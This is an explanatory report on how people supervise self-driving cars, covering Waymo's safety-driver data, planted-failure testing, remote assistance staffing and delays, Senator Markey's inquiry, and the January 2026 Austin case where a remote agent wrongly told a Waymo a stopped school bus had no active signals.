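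These findings come from interviews and observation at a company that saves money when it puts one person in a car instead of two. They also concern tiredness, and a colleague in the next seat is probably much better at deterring a driver from streaming television than at noticing that the driver is drowsy. But even an alert passenger would normally have to warn the driver rather than brake, which uses up some of the few seconds available.

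Waymo and the AVSC both accept a single driver once the system or the driver is sufficiently advanced. Waymo starts new drivers in pairs and lets qualified ones work alone with certain software releases. This makes sense if the second person is there to handle the workload of a car that keeps making mistakes. But a second person who is there to keep the first one attentive is needed most when the car seldom fails, because that is when attention is hardest to maintain. Koopman and Osyk also warned against relaxing supervision as the car improves. The AVSC notes that monitoring drivers may become more important as failures grow rarer, and Favaro and colleagues caution against assuming that late-stage prototypes need less of it.

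### Evidence from 6.1 million miles

The best evidence that trained safety drivers prevent crashes comes from *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained drivers at the wheel, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. Each time a driver took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not.

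The simulation started from the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data at the moment of the takeover. It ran the same software version the car had been using and predicted the car's path for the next few seconds. If that path crossed the recorded path of another road user, the researchers replaced the recording with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a crash, because the other person might have reacted to the change in the car's behavior. They then checked again, and if the two still collided, they estimated how severe the impact would have been.

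More than 99.9% of takeovers made no difference to whether the car hit anything. The totals below cover the remaining takeovers and the contacts that actually happened, for cars with a safety driver on board.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Driver took over and avoided a contact that the simulation predicted | 27 |
| Driver took over and made a contact less severe | 2 |
| Contact happened, and no takeover softened it | 17 |
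| Total contacts expected without a safety driver | 46 |

On these figures, the drivers prevented 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%. With so few events, the true share could plausibly be between about 44% and 72%. The 59% is close to a real catch rate because the 46 contacts include those that drivers failed to prevent.

The 59% probably understates how well the drivers did. In 13 of the 17 contacts where no takeover softened the impact, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, which a safety driver can seldom do much to prevent. Without those 13, the drivers prevented 27 of 33 potential contacts, or 82%. That figure is somewhat too high, since it leaves out cases partly because the drivers did not prevent them.

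Some of the crashes that safety drivers avoided by taking over could have hurt people. Late one night, a vehicle came the wrong way down a Waymo's lane. In a simulation of what would have happened without the takeover, the Waymo braked to a stop and the oncoming vehicle hit it at 29 mph. In another case, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign, and the simulated Waymo had slowed only from 44 to 31 mph when they collided.

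Without the safety drivers, the cars would have had a contact about once every 133,000 miles. A safety driver covering 60,000 miles a year would face such an event roughly every two years, much less often than any hazard in the laboratory experiments. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people can't supervise a machine that seldom fails.

These data are weaker evidence about a failure like the one in Tempe. Nearly all the events began with another road user's mistake, such as pulling out of a driveway without yielding, and experienced drivers have years of practice at spotting those. A driver who reliably avoids sideswipes might still miss a rare failure that kills someone. The Waymo did not hit a pedestrian or cyclist in any of the events, real or simulated. Schwall and colleagues also warn that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw conclusions about severe crashes, and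 none of the 46 contacts was severe.

The results also depend on Waymo's proprietary models of human behaviour. Each model gives one fixed response to a situation, but real drivers vary and are sometimes looking elsewhere. So some predicted collisions might never have happened, and some takeovers that appeared to make no difference might have prevented a crash.

The study also cannot show which of Waymo's practices worked, because it had no comparison group that lacked any of them. The company chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, banned handheld phones and monitored them continually for drowsiness. The drivers were busier than the rarity of collisions suggests. If 27 predicted contacts made up less than 0.1% of takeovers, there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles. Most had nothing to do with safety, but a driver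 probably took the wheel about once a shift.

### Giving the task back

Taking the wheel from time to time may keep people attentive. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, using much the same flight simulation as the complacency experiments. During the first 40 minutes, people caught few of the faults that the automatic routine missed. Some of them then monitored the instruments without the routine for ten minutes. When the routine came back on, they caught significantly more of the faults it missed over the remaining 40 minutes than people who had relied on it throughout.

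A test programme could easily copy this by having safety drivers drive manually for ten minutes in every hour. It would lose a sixth of its automated test time, but drivers would regain some attention and a feel for the steering. Waymo's test missions already include stretches of manual driving, though Favaro and colleagues do not present these as a remedy for complacency. It is uncertain whether the benefit carries over from monitoring instruments to watching traffic. Participants in the experiment had other tasks competing for their attention, and a safety driver who only watches may fail for different reasons.

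Frequent handovers also create the risk that a driver will switch the system off without noticing. Favaro and colleagues give the example of a driver who hits a pothole and accidentally taps the accelerator. The car is then under manual control, but the driver may think the system is still driving. Their framework therefore includes a second alert if the driver does nothing after control passes to them.

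### Fake weapons in real luggage

Manual driving may restore attention, but it does not measure what share of the AI's failures a safety driver catches. Planting failures on purpose could both restore attention and measure that share. The best-known example comes from airports in the United States and Europe, where software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. After a screener reports or misses one, the software shows a message revealing that the item was artificial, and it records any miss.

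These images make targets more common, give screeners immediate feedback and give managers each screener's detection rate. Bainbridge raised the problem that operators would stop trusting a computer if it were deliberately made to fail more often. The images avoid this because the X-ray machine is working normally and the screener knows that somebody else put the picture there.

*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) offers some support for the idea. Several attempts to get people to report rare targets more readily failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. The improvement lasted into periods when targets were rare and feedback was absent. People became more willing to report a target, which also means more false alarms. A false alarm at an airport means a few minutes spent searching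 a bag, but on the road it may mean braking suddenly in front of another car.

Good results on planted images do not prove that the whole checkpoint works. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Planted images test whether a screener recognises a weapon on a screen, while the undercover attempts also tested the body scanners, the pat-downs and the rest of the checkpoint.

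### How many planted failures are enough

Suppose a safety driver catches every planted failure. How many must there be before the company can rule out a serious miss rate? If the driver misses a share m of failures, and each one is independent of the others, the chance of catching n in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ

If drivers catch every planted failure, the company needs 59 planted failures to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. Drivers who missed 5% of failures would have only about a 4.8% chance of catching all 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). To be equally confident that the miss rate is below 1%, the company needs 299.

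| Miss rate to rule out | Planted failures needed if the driver catches all | Planted failures needed if the driver misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

At one planted failure a week, a single driver would need more than a year to complete 59 tests and nearly six years to complete 299. A fleet of 100 drivers would complete 299 in three weeks, but the result would describe only their average. Uber had 254 safety drivers in Tempe. If five of them had never watched the road and the rest had caught every failure, the drivers would have caught all of 59 randomly assigned failures about 31% of the time. The company would then have correctly declared a miss rate below 5%, even though five cars had no working backup. A fleet test therefore also needs something like an attention camera to find individual drivers who are not watching.

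Planting failures also changes what the company is measuring. If the car fails dangerously once every 100,000 miles, a driver who covers 60,000 miles a year would normally face a dangerous failure about every 20 months. Planting one every week would make failures nearly 90 times as common. The measured catch rate would apply only while the planting continued, and only to real failures that resembled the planted ones.

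### Planting failures on the road

The simplest way to plant a driving failure is to make the car do something wrong, which engineers call fault injection. The AVSC recommends it for training on closed courses and in simulators, but says companies should "never" use it to evaluate drivers on public roads. A driver who missed 5% of failures would miss about three out of 59, and each miss would leave a car driving incorrectly in traffic.

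A company could reduce that danger by programming the car to correct itself. This is feasible because the car would know about a planted failure in advance, whereas it cannot recognise a real failure of perception. It might drift slightly on an empty stretch of road and recover after two seconds if the driver did nothing. But nearby drivers could still react to the drift, and safety drivers might learn to recognise that one error without getting better at noticing a pedestrian the car has missed. Some of the Volvo employees saw their car leave its lane and still drove into the obstacle 15 minutes later.

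Waymo's framework contains a milder version. If a driver has not interacted with the car for a while, the system can play a spoken question about current driving conditions, which the driver answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. A wrong or late answer triggers another question, and a second miss triggers an intervention, such as a call from support staff or, if the driver seems very tired, an instruction to pull over. The timing of the questions varies so that experienced drivers cannot predict it, and drivers with recent misses may get more questions. Drivers may ignore any question that would distract them from driving safely.

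These prompts are safe and give a continuous record of how responsive each driver is. Favaro and colleagues cite research in which similar tasks improved driving performance but raised alertness only briefly. Unlike the prompts, a silent failure gives the driver no signal to respond. Vasquez had responded promptly to an alarm earlier that night, so she might well have passed such a test. A question about what is on the road is harder to answer by reflex, though a quick glance up might be enough.

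The car's ordinary small mistakes could serve as a safer and more realistic test. A system still in development sometimes stops too far over a line or hesitates at a green light, and engineers can find many of these errors later in the recordings. A company could estimate how closely each driver was watching by checking which errors the driver noted at the time. This method would not measure the driver's ability to take over, and it would work less well as the car made fewer mistakes.

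Remote staff could be tested with almost no safety risk. A company could mix recorded scenes into the requests from its cars, compare each answer with the known correct one, and make sure that no car acted on it. Someone who handled ten such requests a day would complete 299 in six weeks. The company would have to keep the dummy requests from delaying answers to real ones, and the test would not cover dangerous situations in which a car fails to ask for help. It is unclear whether any robotaxi company tests its remote staff this way, or plants driving failures for its safety drivers.

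## How remote assistance for robotaxis works

Remote staff at a robotaxi company wait for cars to send them questions, instead of watching one car for its whole trip as a safety driver does. Waymo, the leading robotaxi provider in the United States, chose this arrangement after it tried to rely on ordinary drivers and gave up.

### Why Waymo stopped asking drivers to watch

The decision goes back to the early trial in which some Google employees fell asleep while supervising the system on the freeway. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers commuted in the cars and had signed forms promising to pay attention 100% of the time. One still turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

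The volunteers liked the system and found their commute less tiring. One woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner when she got home. But the commute was less tiring largely because the volunteers had stopped concentrating, which they had promised not to do.

In 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, showed journalists some of the footage and said it was hard for such drivers to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness", according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. The company dropped the feature a couple of days after one employee napped at the wheel, at about 55 mph according to Business Insider. Krafcik's explanation, that people were more likely to trust the system too much as it improved, was close to Bainbridge's.

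Google had considered adding features to keep drivers engaged, as Ford later did with its camera, but was discouraged partly by the time drivers need to take over. Waymo cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers took five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a federal study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. The average in the research literature is much shorter, at 2.72 seconds, but it measures only the time until the driver first touches the wheel or pedal, and the 17-second figure describes the slowest drivers.

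Apart from safety, Google wanted to carry people who cannot drive, and a car that needs a capable driver on board is no use to them. There is also a commercial reason to take the person out of the car. A taxi company saves little by automating the driving if it still pays someone to sit in every car, whereas one person in an operations centre can help dozens of cars.

The change also left the car's software to decide when to involve a human. But nobody has to watch constantly, and a slow answer should do no harm. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes this as an explicit safety requirement for Aurora's driverless trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request for any reason, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

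### One request from start to finish

Waymo's 2024 explainer *Fleet response* gives the example of a car that comes to roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and could be closing either of two lanes. The car's software interprets the scene and estimates how reliable that interpretation is. If the estimate is low, a well-designed car slows down or stops somewhere safe and sends its sensor data to a person, according to *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026).

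Waymo's system sends the question to an available agent certified for that type of request. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras beside a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. In this example, the agent selects the lane that the cones close. In harder cases, the agent can request a particular lane or propose a path. Other requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the car is occupied or needs cleaning.

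The car keeps working on the problem while it waits for an agent. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated 17 February 2026 that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves its question before an agent answers. When an agent does answer, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car.

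An agent's answer is only advice, which the car checks against its sensor data and can use, delay or reject. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a route around an obstruction, and the car waits because a cyclist is about to ride into that path. If the car still cannot proceed, it stays where it is until Waymo's roadside staff drive it away.

Waymo's cars sometimes need an agent's help to proceed, although Waymo describes that help as a redundancy because the car asks for it "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. The car is in full control of its driving but can't move until a person answers, which becomes a problem when the agents have more requests than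 they can handle.

The car's power to reject advice protects it much better against advice that would send it into an obstacle than against advice based on a misreading of a sign, a signal or a row of cones. If an agent sends it down a lane with a cyclist in it, the sensors will show the cyclist. But if the agent names the wrong lane at the roadworks, and that lane is empty for the next hundred feet, the car has little basis for rejecting the answer, since it asked because it could not tell which lane was closed. In Austin, a Waymo acted on an agent's wrong answer about a school bus.

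### Delay

The median one-way delay between a car and a remote agent is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). Pictures have to reach the agent and an answer has to come back, so the round trip to a centre abroad takes about half a second. A car at 25 mph travels 18 feet in that time.

A delay in which the car travels 18 feet would be a serious handicap for somebody steering it, but it hardly matters when telling a stationary car which lane is closed, because looking at the scene and choosing an answer takes several times as long as the delay. The time a person needs to respond also rules out any role in an emergency. In the Tempe crash or on Volvo's test track, a remote agent would have spent most of the few seconds available working out what the pictures showed. McNamara writes in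 the letter that Waymo does not design these requests to help avoid collisions, which the car has to do by itself.

### The Event Response Team

Waymo's most senior remote agents, all of them in the United States, make up its Event Response Team. After a crash, they talk to the passengers and the police, arrange towing and collect the data that regulators require. Waymo designs its collision alerts to reach staff in about a tenth of a second. The car is meant to pull over after a collision even if no one confirms that it happened.

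The team also has a tool that is the closest Waymo comes to remote control. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at one of several fixed angles, until it is out of traffic. As of February 2026, no agent had used the tool outside training.

McNamara states that Waymo has never used remote driving. An agent who can choose only between fixed angles at walking pace is clearly not driving in the ordinary sense, but does decide that the car should move and roughly where it should go. Shi and colleagues found that some writers put such acts in a separate category, remote intervention. Tesla lets its remote staff do more, including control the car directly at up to 10 mph.

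If nobody has used a tool in a real incident, the first agent who needs it will be unpracticed with it under pressure, with a car stopped beside fast traffic and probably a passenger inside. Bainbridge had this kind of situation in mind when she argued that rare interventions call for the most training.

### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Waymo gave these figures for its whole service in February 2026:

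| | |
|---|---|
| Remote agents on duty at any time, including the Event Response Team | about 70 |
| Vehicles in the fleet | 3,000 |
| Rides per week | over 400,000 |
| Miles per week | over 4 million |

That makes about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty, but not all of the cars are on the road at once. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour across the fleet. If the cars average 20 mph (an assumption, since Waymo gives no speed), about 1,200 are typically moving at a time, or 17 per agent. Nobody can supervise 17 cars on different streets the way a safety driver supervises one. These numbers support Waymo's statement that its agents do not oversee the fleet, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes them as "overseeing" it.

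Waymo does not publish how often its cars get help. The staffing figures do set an upper limit, because 70 people can answer only so many questions. A week has 168 hours, so the agents work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours between them. Dividing 400,000 rides by that figure gives 34 rides per agent-hour, which leaves about 106 seconds of an agent's time for each ride. If an average session takes s seconds, then

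sessions per ride ≤ 106 / s

Each ride accounts for about ten miles of driving, including miles driven without a passenger, so the limit can also be stated in miles.

| Average length of a session | Most sessions possible per ride | Fewest miles between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10.6 | 0.9 |
| 30 seconds | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 60 seconds | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 2 minutes | 0.9 | 11 |

The true rate must be well below these limits, which assume that all 70 agents are answering questions every second of the day. In practice, some are on the phone to the police. Requests also arrive at irregular times, so if agents were always busy, a queue would build up and they could not reply within seconds. If agents are busy half of the time, the limit for 30-second sessions falls to about 1.8 per ride.

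The calculation puts an upper limit only on the number of sessions in which an agent does some work. Cars may send many more requests than that and resolve them before anyone replies. The calculation doesn't set a lower limit, because if Waymo keeps plenty of people in reserve, one session per hundred rides would fit the staffing figures as well as one per ride.

At one session per ride, each agent would answer 34 questions an hour and stay in practice, while at one session per hundred rides, each would wait about three hours between questions. Waiting for a request is easier than watching a road, but someone who has done nothing for three hours may not quickly understand an odd scene in a city they have never visited.

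The work also changes as the software improves. McNamara says that Waymo's cars send fewer requests per mile than they used to. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Senator Markey that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 involved getting round unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. Its engineers had automated the most common request. The staff are left with the problems that engineers have not yet solved, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

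By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, up from six in February, and its cars kept encountering situations they had no set way to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The February ratios may therefore no longer hold. Each new city has different signs, junctions and driving habits, so requests for help could rise faster than miles driven for a while, even if the software is improving.

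### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the commerce committee, wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. At a hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told him that some of the company's agents were in the Philippines. The exchange went viral, and many people took it to mean that workers abroad were driving American robotaxis (Hawkins, *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, 2026). Markey published the results of his inquiry at the end of March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

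| Company | Where its remote staff work | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to the car |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
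| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 |

No federal standard exists for a safe delay, and Markey's office concludes that each company has in effect set its own. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Its argument that every millisecond counts "when an AV suddenly finds itself in a dangerous situation" applies poorly to remote assistance, because answers take seconds and a car that needed human advice to escape sudden danger would be badly designed however fast its connection.

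Waymo was the only company with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and must hold a Philippine driving licence, but not an American one. Markey's office considers this an unprecedented risk because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in the road rules where its cars drive, tests them on each type of request, recertifies them every six months and leaves the most complex emergencies to its team in the United States. Motional also has a few agents without a licence, because a disability prevents them from getting one.

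A driving licence is weak evidence of how well an agent will answer a car's questions. Most of the driving test concerns handling a car, which remote assistants never do. But the questions are often about the meaning of signs and signals, and an agent who learned to drive elsewhere could plausibly make more mistakes on those. Waymo could settle this by publishing how often agents at each site answer wrongly. It must have some figures on this, because it assesses its agents on correctness and speed.

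All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Markey's office considers this the most important gap, because cars that need frequent help are less autonomous than the companies suggest. May Mobility, which runs small driverless fleets for cities, said that companies measure the rate differently, so the numbers could be misleading. McNamara called Waymo's rate a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS".

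The companies have a point that the request rate is hard to interpret. A car can send few requests because it interprets nearly everything correctly, or because it fails to detect when it hasn't. Miller, who writes a newsletter on automated driving, argues that without remote assistance, a car facing something unfamiliar would either freeze or proceed "with unwarranted confidence", so a request for help is a sign of good design. But Miller criticises the industry for preferring not to draw attention to the practice. Publishing only the request rate might do harm if companies competed to lower it by making their cars less likely to request help when they need it.

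That is an argument for publishing more figures rather than withholding this one. The request rate and the length of sessions would together show how close the staff are to their limit, and how much closer they get in a storm or a power cut. California regulators collect a related measure by requiring companies to report each "stoppage event", in which a car stops for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo claims confidentiality for these quarterly figures as well, and objects that nobody can be certain the car needed help without an expert review of each stop. The measure would also miss every session that ends within two minutes, which is presumably nearly all of them.

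Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing a bill that would cover where remote staff are located, their qualifications and their connection delays, and would require reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### The outside audit

In November 2025 Waymo announced an independent audit of its remote assistance programme by TÜV SÜD, the certification body that had earlier audited Argo AI's test drivers. The auditors reviewed how Waymo trains its agents and puts its procedures into practice, and spent several days watching operations at one of its sites. They also examined whether the agents' work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. They confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC industry consortium's 2023 best practice for remote assistance.

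The audit is useful because a company may not follow its own rules. Uber also had rules for its safety drivers before the Tempe crash, and an auditor who spent a few days in its offices might well have discovered that managers seldom looked at the video. But TÜV SÜD was checking whether Waymo follows the industry's own guidance, and Waymo's account of the audit contains no measurement of how well remote assistance works. It does not give the share of answers that were wrong, the time the slowest answers took, or how often a car rejected bad advice. It also gives no estimate of how often a car should have asked for help and did not.

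An error rate would be particularly useful because some features of the job could encourage mistakes. If agents should answer yes to nearly every request to confirm that a junction is clear, they may start to say yes too readily. Screeners and volunteers in the low-prevalence experiments did something similar when targets were rare. Waymo measures its agents partly on speed, which could make this more likely. But it also withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, and agents can rewind the video and look again. Only an error rate would show which influence is stronger, and planting requests with known answers would be an inexpensive way to measure it.

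### When the car has no doubt

Even if remote agents answered every request perfectly, a large gap in oversight would remain, because a car that misreads a scene but rates its reading as reliable sends no request. Waymo can't close that gap by adding agents or training them better.

Engineers have to design the software to detect when it is having difficulty. Uber's software in Tempe kept changing its classification of Herzberg, but Uber had not programmed it to treat the changes as a sign of uncertainty.

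Companies can set their cars to request help more readily, but agents then have to handle many more requests. As a made-up example, suppose a fleet dangerously misreads 100 scenes in a million rides. If its cars request help whenever their confidence is below 90%, they do so for about 60 of the 100. Raising the threshold to 99% increases that to 75, but the cars then send ten times as many requests, nearly all of them about scenes they had read correctly. In the remaining 25 scenes, the software was wrong but its confidence was above 99%. Catching those would require requests about almost every scene, which would take far more than the 106 seconds of agent time available for each ride.

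A company can also require its cars to ask for help in certain situations, however confident they are. Waymo appears to do some of this, since its cars sometimes ask when they could confidently proceed. A rule that cars must ask at every dark traffic light would catch confident errors there. Such a rule works only for situations the engineers thought of, and only if the car recognises them. For example, a car that mistakes a dark traffic light for a signpost will not apply the rule.

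Other people may notice a confident error that the car does not. Passengers can call for help through the app or a screen in the car, but unlike a safety driver, they have no brake pedal and no duty to watch, and many are looking at their phones. Engineers find further errors in the recordings afterwards and can correct the software, but too late to help a pedestrian the car has already failed to see.

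When a driverless car is confident but wrong, remote staff therefore almost never catch the error. The car also has to avoid by itself the kind of contacts that Waymo's safety drivers used to prevent. McNamara reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo was involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Remote staff were available throughout those miles, but they do not help with avoiding collisions, so most of that record must be due to the car's own driving.

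## The Austin school bus case: a remote agent gives the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent about it. The agent gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past while the bus was picking up students.

### What happened on East Oltorf Street

The best account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that relies on video. At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms, the hinged stop signs on its side, were extended. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no median, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

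The empty Waymo was approaching the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, this time on the Waymo's side of the road, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove on past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

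The agent could have prevented the Waymo's violation by giving the right answer, and had a much easier task than a safety driver. The car was standing still, no passenger was waiting to get anywhere, and the agent did not have to notice the problem unprompted. The agent may even have caused the violation, because the car had stopped correctly and might have stayed there if the agent had not given the wrong answer. A catch rate does not count that kind of harm. But the car might have moved off anyway, as other Waymos had done.

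The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, despite School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The investigation opened in January 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

### The violations before and after the recall

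The first incident to draw attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo that came out of a side street next to a stopped bus, paused, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, near students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, the agency thought earlier incidents were likely.

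The Austin school district could count how often Waymos illegally passed its buses because it had put cameras on all 519 of them in 2024. By mid-January 2026, it had recorded 24 violations since the start of the school year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In one of the earlier cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

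Waymo traced the problem to a software release that reached most of its cars in mid-September 2025. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company designs its cars to stay out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. The new release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus, or were about to, determined that they were in its way and drove on. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that gave priority to staying stopped. In December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

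On 20 November the district's lawyer wrote that five more violations had occurred since Waymo announced the fix on 5 November, and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Those violations were weak evidence that the fix had failed, because some cars did not get the update until 17 November. The violations on 12 and 14 January are much stronger evidence. The second involved a different bus, on a special-needs route, and the NTSB has not reported that a remote agent played any part in it.

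The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its software fixes were sufficient. A pause would have prevented the violation on 12 January, which happened within the morning hours. Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers back in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven of the district's buses, but the district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

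In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update.

Even an update that prevented most violations could have left more than half of the total after its release, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, while the period since then could include most of a school year. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled between October 2025 and February 2026. NHTSA's finding shows that the update did not eliminate the problem, but not how much it helped. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software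 Fix* (2026) reports that the agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That probably reflects some improvement, although schools were closed for part of that time, and a car is cited only if somebody catches it. For example, Waymo's own monitoring found the first violation it attributes to the faulty release, and that violation did not lead to a citation.

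### How often a person was involved

It is not publicly known how many of these violations involved a remote agent. The NTSB has described an agent's role only in the 12 January incident.

NHTSA had asked Waymo about this six weeks earlier, in a letter dated 3 December (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It asked what role remote assistance plays around stopped school buses and what criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also requested the time of the car's request for help in each incident and video of any help it received, so Waymo's replies should contain the number.

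The recall report does not mention remote staff, and the fault it describes could occur without them. If the software wrongly determines that the car is blocking a bus, the car can drive on without contacting a remote agent. If most of the autumn violations happened that way, they were confident errors, which remote agents have almost no chance of catching. On 12 January, the software was uncertain and the car requested remote help. An update that changes how the software ranks its priorities would not necessarily prevent a violation caused by a remote agent's wrong answer, so two separate faults may have led to the same kind of violation.

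The update may have made the agents' answers more important. A car that no longer drives on by itself waits until the bus's signals turn off or an agent tells it they are off. This is conjecture, but NHTSA could test it by comparing how often cars sent agents requests for help at school buses before and after the update.

### Why the agent may have answered "No"

Any explanation of the agent's wrong answer is also conjecture for now, because the NTSB has not said what the agent saw or how long the agent took to reply.

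Connection delay is among the least likely, because it is a fraction of a second and neither the car nor the bus was moving.

Poor video quality could have contributed. The bus's red lights were flashing, and a video feed that drops or blurs frames can make a flashing light look as if it is off. After the NTSB published its preliminary report, Waymo said it was working with the district on tests to better understand the buses' lighting patterns, according to School Bus Fleet. But stop arms stay out between flashes, and both of the bus's stop arms were on the side nearer to the Waymo. Waymo's agents can also rewind the video.

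The wording of the question may have mattered more. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. An agent could answer "no" because the vehicle was a delivery truck, because it was a school bus with its lights off, or because the agent was looking at the wrong vehicle, and the car could not tell which. The question also doesn't mention the stop arms, which were probably the easiest part of the scene to recognise. An agent asked to click on the stop arm, or to confirm that there wasn't one, would have had to look for it.

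The traffic may also have misled the agent. Four cars drove past the bus before the agent answered, and at a glance, moving traffic suggests that a bus is not holding anyone up. The passing cars may have misled the Waymo as well. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that they prompted it to ask for help, though the NTSB gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, the same lawbreaking drivers misled both the car and the agent, and a backup is much less useful when it makes the same mistakes as the machine.

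The agent may also have answered wrongly out of haste or habit. Waymo measures its agents partly on speed. If most of the school buses they are asked about are parked with their lights off, they may get used to answering "No", as the low-prevalence effect would predict.

The agent's location probably contributed little to the wrong answer. The agent worked in Michigan, and drivers in every US state have to stop for school buses. Markey's office worried about agents abroad, but we can't tell from this one case whether they make more or fewer mistakes.

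### Whether a car can judge the advice it asked for

Waymo's cars can reject an agent's advice, but this did not help on East Oltorf Street. The lane ahead was clear, and the advice was wrong only because of what the bus's lights and stop arms meant, which was the question the car had sent to the agent.

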